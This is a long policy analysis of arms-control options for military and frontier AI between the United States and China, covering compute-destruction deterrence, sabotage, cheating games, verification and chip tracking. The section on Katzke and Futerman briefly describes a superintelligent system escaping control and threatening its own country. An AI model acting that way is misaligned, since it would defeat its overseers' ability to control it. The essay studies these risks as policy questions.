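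Companies would keep building data centres during the deal, which would make its collapse more dangerous. Kokotajlo gives the example of developers who are a year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. By 2033, with more chips and better methods, they might need only a month. To address this, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began.

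The new chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. More crudely, the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips before the rival could capture them, which would serve the same purpose. The host countries would have to agree, and he suggests offering them money or part ownership.

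This is close to the exchange of hostages that Schelling described in 1960. Each government gives its rival the power to do it great economic harm, so each has a reason to behave. But a government could also threaten to use that power in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that the threat would work. By the plan's own figures, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make a runaway race about five times faster. A race that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 (365/5^2) and less than a day in 2040 (365/5^4). Even a few days of delay in detecting a violation or deciding how to respond could be too long.

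A country might also decide not to act when the other breaks the deal. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres only by inviting the destruction of its own. To prevent a quick recovery, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of their economies. China would also end up further behind. In the plan's projection for 2040, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States. After mutual destruction, each country would have only the chips it had stored since before the deal, leaving China with about a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

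Forethought suggests that if a country broke the deal, highly reliable AI systems could bomb its data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would remove the person who might recognize a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983. It would also conflict with the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement.

A less drastic alternative is to stop building chip factories and data centres, and let models improve slowly through better software. This would leave less computing power for a sudden race. It would also be easier to reverse, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. But software is much easier to steal than a data centre, so secret projects would benefit more from any progress. Forethought leans towards starting this way, though it is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

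The plan might also favour China. The United States would share its methods and let China nearly catch up in computing power, so China would be in a much better position if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States was probably less likely than China to want a deal, because the leading country tends to think things are going well. The plan satisfies the principle of mutual security only if American leaders come to believe they would be safer tied with China under controls than ahead without them.

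### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of restraint that needs no treaty. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, perhaps first by hacking and eventually by attacking its data centres. If the threat were credible, no state would try. According to Longterm Wiki, supporters think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers and could lead to cooperation and inspections. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls compute destruction "a version of MAIM". Under Plan A, however, the two sides would agree to make themselves vulnerable.

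The comparison with nuclear deterrence holds in some respects. Neither side has to trust the other, and both stay vulnerable. The targets are also large data centres, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate those with as few as 10,000 H100 chips.

States have sabotaged a rival's technology before. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks did not settle the conflict, and the two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026. Attacking a Chinese or American data centre would be far riskier, because China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

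Critics at three research organizations, including the institute where Scher works, have questioned the analogy, according to Longterm Wiki. They object that the red lines are unclear, progress is hard to observe and sabotage could escalate. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. A training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP might produce an office assistant or a step towards superintelligence, and the building would look the same in a satellite image either way. A government could therefore strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Under a treaty with a numerical ceiling, both sides would at least know where the line was.

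The decision to carry out the threat also differs. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already been hit, but one that sabotages an AI project has to start the fight itself, while its own data centres are still intact.

As an illustration, suppose a state that sabotages a rival's AI project would lose its own data centres. Suppose also that this loss counts as a harm of 10, that the rival's success would be a harm of 100, and that sabotage works half the time. Sabotage then reduces the expected harm from the rival by 50 times the rival's chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20 percent. If sabotage also carries a 2 percent risk of a war with a harm of 1,000, its expected harm rises from 10 to 30, and the rival's chance of success has to be above 60 percent. A state that waits until it is that sure of the rival's success may act too late, because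 the rival could already have copied its model to another site.

MAIM also gives each state a reason to bury, scatter or defend its data centres so that rivals can't destroy them. If only one side did this, only that side could race safely. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem in missile defence. MAIM therefore makes both sides secure only while both remain good at spying and sabotage. Neither can be sure how good the other is. If the threat of sabotage did make both sides hold back, and each relied on the other to do the same, that would be a kind of tacit arms control.

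### What armed forces could still do

Neither the draft treaty nor Plan A is designed to stop the military uses of AI that are already common. A drone can recognize vehicles with a very small model. If such a model has 100 million parameters and trains on 10 billion image fragments, it needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP by the same rule of thumb, less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the draft treaty. A single chip from the worked example could train it in about four hours.

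Leaving drones out of an agreement is also more practical. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons to face "severe political challenges". A large data centre is hard to hide, whereas checking weapons would require armies to let foreigners examine the software in their munitions.

Targeting systems could keep improving too. Under the draft treaty, an army could train an existing 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens of its own reports before the training reached 10^22 FLOP. For any further training, it would have to show the data to inspectors from the rival country, which no intelligence service would want to do. Military data centres with more than 16 H100s would also be monitored, though the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

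Existing models can already help with cyberattacks, as the Hugging Face case shows, and a ban on larger training runs would not remove that ability. Scher and colleagues judged their proposed limits against the models of August 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, which a treaty signed now would leave in use. If existing models could already do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran them, and the draft treaty does this only to a limited extent.

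Plan A could give armies considerably more capable AI than the draft treaty would. Kokotajlo wants transparency in research data centres but privacy in those that serve customers, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting models would be available to everyone in the world. Unless governments added separate rules, armed forces could plan operations in the 2030s with AI as capable as the best human experts. Under the draft treaty, the Pentagon's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release would soon have little effect, and rival armies would compete mainly over how well they used the models they already had.

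## Whether both rivals would be safer under limits

Both rivals would have to feel safer with a limit on military AI than without one. The most serious doubt is that AI might give one of them a decisive lead, which its rivals could neither resist nor close. Daley points out that some Cold War treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The problem would arise even if the United States and China agreed only to declare their largest training runs to each other in advance. A country that was behind might welcome the warning, but one that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join, because its declarations would only give its rival time to react.

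This doubt applies much more to limits on frontier AI than to hotlines or rules for uncrewed boats, which would not make the side that is ahead give up its advantage.

### When a cheat can win outright

In the repeated game introduced earlier, a state gets 3 in each period of mutual restraint, 1 in each period of racing and 5 in each period of undetected cheating. Each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so mutual restraint that lasts indefinitely is worth 30 in total. In this game, a state that cheats always faces a capable rival afterwards.

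Suppose instead that the other side catches the cheat after two periods, but that with probability q it is already too late. The cheat then has a decisive lead and gets 5 in every period for good, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50. A cheat that fails to gain such a lead gets

[5 × (1 − 0.9^2) + 1 × 0.9^2] / (1 − 0.9) = 17.6.

Cheating is worth 17.6 + 32.4q on average, which is more than 30 when q is above about 0.38. A state that thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning outright will therefore cheat, even though it expects its rival to notice quickly.

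| Periods before the other side catches the cheat | Cheating pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.06 |

Even instant detection would raise the threshold only to 0.5. Faster detection would probably also lower q, because the rival would have more time to respond. During the Cold War, thousands of warheads kept q close to zero.

The threshold depends on how much winning is worth, and would fall from 0.38 to 0.17 if dominance were worth 10 per period instead of 5. The game also assumes that a failed attempt leads to nothing worse than an arms race and that a successful one carries no danger for the winner. It uses the same q for both countries, though the leading country probably has a better chance of winning than its rival. An agreement requires both governments to believe that their own chances are below the threshold.

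A confident leader could also refuse to sign. Suppose it had the same chance q of winning an open race after two periods, and no chance of losing. Only if q were above about 0.62 would it do better by racing than under an agreement that both sides kept. The threshold is higher because the leader has no secret head start in an open race.

### The American lead in 2026

The size of the American lead gives some idea of how large q might be. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines many tests into a single index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

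Other measures have produced very different results. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed" by March, when the best American model led by 2.7 percent. As late as October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

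By 8 December, however, no Chinese model was in the top ten of a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader, up from 4 in January. Part of the change came from the ranking itself, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. But American companies had also released a series of stronger models, and the gap had grown from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month.

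Even an estimate in months depends on the method. Companies release models at intervals, and two models rarely have exactly the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it or a smooth trend line, and each comparison gives a different gap. In Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, the best models that anyone could download were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. But the top score on the index had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months.

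The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at about 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips, which may account for a third of China's computing power.

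China is unlikely to close this gap soon by making its own chips. In 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia, and without foreign memory chips that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's that year even if it smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply.

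But a country can make up for some of this by concentrating its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that American computing power is spread among many companies, with OpenAI holding 5 to 10 percent of the world total. In its scenario, China starts with 15 percent and puts two-thirds of that into one national project. If China did the same with the 10 percent that Epoch AI now estimates it has, the project would have nearly 7 percent, about as much as the scenario gives OpenAI.

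### Whether a lead of months could become permanent

Rivals have closed past technological leads fairly quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The monopoly was not decisive even then, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

AI leads have been shorter still. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, its founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match the model within six to twelve months, according to the essay *Before parity*. In July, British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still significantly worse at hacking than the newest models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Copying may also become harder. In November, Ahmed reported that Chinese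 models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that neither the United States nor China is likely to win outright. The United States leads in the most advanced models and computing power, but China could lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and building AI into machines and factories. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". In an earlier paper, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre counted at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations.

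Kahl wrote in January that Chinese companies were catching up at the frontier, which looks less convincing after the autumn. His point about separate races has held up better, because an army with the best model still has to put it into weapons and train people to use it. But this will not persuade someone who expects superintelligence, because such a system could presumably also design better factories and weapons, so a lead in one race would produce a lead in the others.

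Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions for a decisive lead. AI would have to improve military power so suddenly that rivals had no time to catch up or interfere, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. The second condition is very demanding because even if the United States could destroy or intercept 99 percent of China's 600 or so warheads, about six would get through, and no American president could be confident of surviving the political consequences of losing even one city. No AI system is publicly known to offer anything close to that protection.

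An ordinary lead of seven months therefore looks far from decisive, and a cautious government should probably put q well below 0.38 today. Automated AI research could change this. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. Suppose automation eventually made the leading country's research ten times as fast, and its rival took seven months to reach the same point. In those seven months, the leader would make as much progress as it previously made in almost six years. A shortage of chips or slow experiments could prevent such a jump, and new weapons would still take time to build. But if the jump happened, q could rise within months, possibly without the rival knowing.

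### If the race itself is dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive lead, and that governments understand this and put survival first. These assumptions are usually given as reasons to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they are also reasons to avoid a race.

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have a strong motive to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps by hacking or with conventional weapons. Secrecy would not solve the problem. If the rival's spies could get in, it would steal the research and keep up, and if they could not, it might see an attack as its only option. A rival might hold off attacking if it thought it could win the race, but the two would then be so close that neither could slow down for safety without risking a loss.

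A government that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is more likely if AI can give one country a decisive lead, though they do not estimate how likely. AI would give such a lead only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system able to defeat every rival army would also threaten its own country if it escaped control.

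Even a system that obeyed orders would give enormous power to the few people who commanded it, and Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy. This danger may be a weaker deterrent than the other two, because the people deciding whether to race might expect to hold that power themselves.

In the repeated game, even a small risk of such a disaster can make restraint the better choice. If q is 0.5 and there is no such risk, cheating is worth 33.8 and restraint 30, so a state does better by cheating. If every attempt to gain a decisive lead carries some chance of a disaster worth −100, restraint is better when that chance is above about 3 percent. Even for a state that is sure to win if it avoids disaster, restraint is better when the chance is a little above 13 percent.

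Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that monitoring could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

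That conclusion depends on the small difference between 0 and 1 in the right-hand column, which means that being the only one to hold back is hardly worse than an open race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also say that a government would treat being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome were worth −100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be about 93 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Imperfect monitoring is therefore enough only if an open race is almost as bad as being the only one to hold back. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone believe this, but a government that expects to keep control of its AI does not.

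Their own example shows the same difficulty. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad for the United States, it will build superintelligence. An agreement would change this decision only if it lowered the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

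How likely a rival is to attack is also uncertain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries losing the race regularly ended up fighting the leader. But American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it, although they greatly feared a Chinese bomb. States may tolerate a rival's dangerous project because they hope to deter the rival later. They would lose that hope if they recognized in time that the project would give the rival a decisive lead.

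### Uncertainty and stronger defences

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no government can be confident of winning. It does not know what its rival has invented or stolen, or whether a system that works in tests will work against an enemy. In 2023 the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside its critical infrastructure for years, in an operation known as Volt Typhoon. Even if a government could be confident of winning, it would be in danger, because a rival that saw it was losing might take desperate action, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above the coast so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone.

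Uncertainty can also push governments to race, since each has to allow for the possibility that the other is ahead. Drexler accepts this. In the *Coercive Cooperation* essay, AI Prospects says that under such deep uncertainty, a policy of deterrence becomes hard to tell apart from an attempt at superiority. The payoffs for the two sides, with the row player's first, are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
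|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **Seek domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

A state certain of success would still gain 5 by dominating a cooperative rival, so this game is not quite a trust dilemma, but the gain is small compared with the risk. If an open race is worth 0 on average and the other side catches a cheat after two periods, cheating is worthwhile only when q is above about 0.94, compared with 0.38 in the original game. Lowering the value of cooperation from 95 to 50 would return the threshold to 0.38.

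Drexler's case therefore depends on cooperation being almost as good as victory. He concedes that his figures count material welfare and may undervalue crushing an adversary or recovering "sacred national soil". For Beijing, that soil could mean Taiwan, and even great wealth might not make up for failing to recover it.

Cooperation would also have to be safe, so Drexler's case depends on AI producing defences that are stronger than attack and verifiably different from it. This seems most plausible for software. AI can help write programs with mathematical proofs that they meet their specifications, and a proof that protects one country's network does not threaten another's. But older software would remain vulnerable for years, and a model that finds flaws can help attackers before defenders have fixed them. *Before parity* proposes a partial remedy, a "defensive catch-up period" after a model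 crosses an agreed capability threshold. Biology is another good case. Drexler suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and stop anyone from making a pandemic organism, which would protect every country, though he recognizes that surveillance on this scale could become oppressive.

Physical weapons are harder to limit to defence. A drone that shoots down other drones might attack people after a software update. Inspectors could more easily check a physical limit such as a short range, but an invading army can use short-range air defences to protect its advance. Missile defence is the worst case because even if inspectors confirmed that every interceptor was purely defensive, the rival would be less safe because it could no longer retaliate. Verifiable defences would make both sides safer only if they left nuclear retaliation possible, or if the two countries had first given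 up the weapons the defences were meant to stop.

Timing is another weakness. Drexler himself says that large numbers of verifiable defensive weapons would come last, after secure software, new ways to verify agreements and an enormous expansion of manufacturing. He thinks countries could race for a while and turn to defence later, using the factories and skills they had built up. But the same factories could make offensive weapons, and the country that had them first might prefer to use its advantage.

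### Negotiating from behind

China may also object to limits because it would be negotiating from a weaker position. *Before parity* argues from the American side that, if nuclear history is a guide, credible talks on controlling AI will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. It says the United States should use its lead until then to establish rules that China would also follow if it moved ahead. The essay also warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage. Waiting for parity could therefore be dangerous, especially if the gap keeps growing.

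For decades China was willing to keep far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States because it thought a small force could retaliate. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", in which countries with different arsenals remain vulnerable to each other. By that reasoning, China might accept an American lead in AI as long as that lead did not threaten its own ability to strike back. But its refusal to join nuclear talks suggests that it does not want a treaty to make such inequality permanent.

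China's interest in limits depends largely on how far behind its leaders think they are. If they believed China Daily's figure of 3 percent, they could present an equal ceiling as recognition of China's status, which the Soviet Union valued in 1972. If they looked at the December rankings, they might fear that any freeze would keep China in second place. In January, Chinese technology executives played down their chances of overtaking American companies (eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026)).

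China may also care less about this race than the United States does. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI widely rather than to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. If Chan is right, China would give up relatively little by accepting limits on the most advanced models, but it would also have less reason to make concessions to get them. Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if both governments take the danger seriously.

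Official American policy still treats AI as a race to win. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), which argues against racing, notes that the White House plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race". The Pentagon's January memorandum also describes a race. Xi Jinping's statement in November that AI must always remain under human control emphasizes a shared danger more, but it does not commit China to any limit on its models. By September both countries had voiced concern about the risks (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026), and they have since agreed to talk about them. This is evidence of a shared interest in avoiding accidents and misuse, but neither government has publicly concluded that it would be safer without a lead.

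The kind of limit would also affect who gained. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. A freeze on the total number of chips would preserve that ratio, so China would have good reason to refuse it. An equal ceiling on the size of each training run would let China match the largest American runs with far fewer chips, while American companies could still run more copies of their models and serve more customers. China could accept that more easily, and the United States would keep part of its advantage. But the United States would give up the chance to build a system that nobody else could match, which is the part of its advantage that supporters of a race value most.

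## Whether compliance can be checked without giving away secrets

Two governments could both believe that limits on military AI would make them safer and still fail to sign an agreement, because each would need evidence that the other was complying, and gathering that evidence can endanger the side being inspected. An inspector who visits a data centre to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model may also learn what else runs there, where the site is vulnerable and how its engineers work.

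### Why states refuse inspectors

States almost never let a rival inspect whatever it likes, even though this would remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for arms races. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state may arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to catch secret programmes often enough to deter them, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the agreement.

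In the model, a secret programme costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G to the cheat. The watching state catches an unfinished programme with probability τ. It can reward compliance with concessions worth up to S, which is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race. The cheat loses this reward if it is caught or if its new weapons appear. With D as the discount factor, as in the earlier game, complying pays at least as well as cheating when

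D[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ DλG − k.

Suppose D = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and G = 60. The watching state must have at least a 43 percent chance of catching a secret programme in each period. If G, the value of success, is 90 instead, the required chance rises to 77 percent. If inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of catching a programme would expose too much, the two states can agree to limit the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one.

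Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, states could always find a deal, however decisive the weapon. The watching state would see any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without an agreement. This result is more hopeful than that of the game in the previous section, where a high enough chance of a decisive lead made cheating worthwhile even if it was detected instantly. The results differ because states in Coe and Vaynman's model can offer concessions in other disputes in exchange for restraint. The United States and China would have to find concessions large enough to compensate whichever of them gave up a lead. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

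Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods, starting with Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran his personal security, and nearly all the obstructed visits involved that office, his palaces or similar places. American suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, but Saddam had most reason to fear the inspections that could have settled the question.

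Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept watch. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Even with warships, spying was not fully reliable. The Admiralty expected to notice if a ship was far over its weight limit, but Britain later failed to notice that the Bismarck was.

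The worry that inspections would expose secrets also arose during the Cold War. As early as 1951, a CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would also mean more "sensitive disclosures by the US". The same worry led the United States to retreat from broad inspections in the INF talks. The negotiators solved much of the problem by agreeing to collect less information. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the legal ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device, which measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the legal SS-25, although the two looked alike from outside.

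The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory covers important cases. But the danger of an inspection is hard to measure separately from a government's willingness to accept it. In the mid-1980s Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new estimate of the military risk, but Gorbachev's politics could equally explain it. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in her later work. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she argues in her new book that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

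### How AI compares with missiles and germs

Some technologies are much harder than others to inspect without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are alike, and a close look exposes more when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail most often when both conditions hold, a combination they call the "dead zone".

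They classified 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period. Five cases fell in the dead zone. States reached an agreement on only one of these, biological weapons, and that agreement had no system for checking compliance.

| | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely do people use it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-range missiles since 1970** | Yes | For few purposes |
| **Biological agents since 1953** | No | For few military purposes but many civilian ones |
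| **Autonomous weapons** | Rarely, because the difference is in the software | Widely, since armies and companies use similar drones |
| **AI data centres** | They can see the building but not what it computes | Widely, though few sites are very large |

The first two rows follow Vaynman and Volpe, who also put drones in the dead zone from 2006 onward. They did not classify autonomous weapons or data centres as separate cases, so the last two rows extend their scheme.

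The difficulty of checking compliance can change as a technology develops. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this difference is why SALT I could do without inspectors, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. For AI, governments could develop better sensors, or they could make permitted and forbidden uses look different, for instance by giving most users chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently.

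Vaynman and Volpe place AI in general in the dead zone and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They would rather regulate behaviour, which others can judge by its effects, although they concede that this reveals a violation only after the damage is done. Their prediction is convincing for a treaty covering every military algorithm, but weaker for one covering only the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and so resemble nuclear facilities in physical scale. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet many states let inspectors in because the plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. A data centre would reveal more, since it may serve office workers, intelligence analysts and weapons designers at the same time.

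### Autonomous weapons

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union repeatedly asked the United States to count the Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The United States refused, and the talks failed. Autonomous weapons raise a harder version of this problem, because a harmless machine and a forbidden one can be physically identical.

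A drone might recognize vehicles with its camera, mark one on an operator's screen and attack when the operator presses a button. If a programmer deletes the instruction to wait for the button, the drone chooses its own targets, with no change to its engine, camera or warhead. An army could install the new version after an inspection, or include both versions from the start and let the drone attack on its own whenever the enemy jams its radio link. In the second case, every drone would contain the forbidden software, and a rule could govern only when soldiers switched it on.

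Inspectors could read a drone's program and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. On later visits they could check that sample drones still had the same hash. But the program shows which targets the drone recognizes and therefore how to fool it, so few armies would let a rival read it. Vaynman and Volpe add that even visits to civilian drone factories would expose a country's capacity to build military drones in wartime. Monitoring data centres would not help, because such a drone needs only a small model.

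Logs would give away less. A drone could record what its camera saw, when the operator saw it and when the operator approved the attack. The army could publish a hash of each day's logs, which would reveal nothing about their contents. After a disputed strike, it could hand over the relevant log, and outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed it since the army published the hash. They could also judge whether the operator had properly considered the attack before approving it. An operator who approved 200 attacks in ten minutes would have had an average of three seconds for each. But an army could still forge a log before publishing the hash, or fly some drones that recorded nothing.

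Outsiders can also learn something by watching how weapons behave. A munition that hunts moving vehicles without a radio link must be choosing its targets itself, though a drone with a link may or may not be. If drones kept hitting moving targets under heavy jamming, or a small crew controlled hundreds at once, observers would have good reason to suspect autonomy. But most of this evidence appears only in combat, when it is too late to reassure a neighbour. Rules on range, numbers or areas of operation are easier to check in peacetime, which is why Lamberth and Scharre prefer rules based on features that outsiders can see.

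### Human control of nuclear weapons

A nuclear power that has promised to keep humans in control could publish its launch procedures or let foreign officers watch an exercise. This would show that people can take part in a launch, but not that a machine could not launch without people. To confirm that, inspectors would have to trace every route by which an order can reach a missile. A rival that knew these routes could try to block the orders in a war, so this is probably the most dangerous inspection anyone could propose.

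Even a complete map of those routes would not show how people reach their decisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that American plans would connect nuclear command and communications to a wider military network in which AI organizes and analyses information for commanders. A president could give the order personally after software had selected most of the evidence.

The most convincing physical evidence would come from weapons that nobody can launch quickly. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, crews have to bring them together before a launch. Software could not do this by itself, and satellites may see the crews doing it. But such a force is slower to retaliate and easier to destroy in a surprise attack, and submarines on patrol have to carry their warheads. For weapons that are ready to fire, a rival has to rely on spies and on the reluctance of the other country's leaders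 to give up control.

### Finding and counting the chips

Large training runs leave more physical evidence than software in a drone or a bunker. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew on nuclear inspections for guidance on using this evidence. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. No country is known to have tried to divert a significant amount from a facility under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments gave inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

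The strongest of these inspection systems have had no known major failure, but they have faced only a few known attempts to cheat. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to trace because they are rare and radioactive. Baker still concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable if governments first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited system they can expand later.

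Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track chips rather than search for data centres, because a developer can spread one training run over many sites, while only a few factories make the chips. Inspectors could start at once by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. The first count would be difficult because China would have to declare chips smuggled in violation of American export law, and would probably want a promise that it could keep them.

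Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer a coded message from a nearby server, and the server would time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that the chip is still in the region, but not which building it is in. However, a thief who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers could make it appear to be anywhere.

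Satellite images and electricity use help monitors find hidden sites, because thousands of chips need a great deal of power and cooling. Monitors can learn much less from this evidence about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could recognize a forbidden training run from power consumption alone if a government tried to disguise the run.

### Checking what the chips compute

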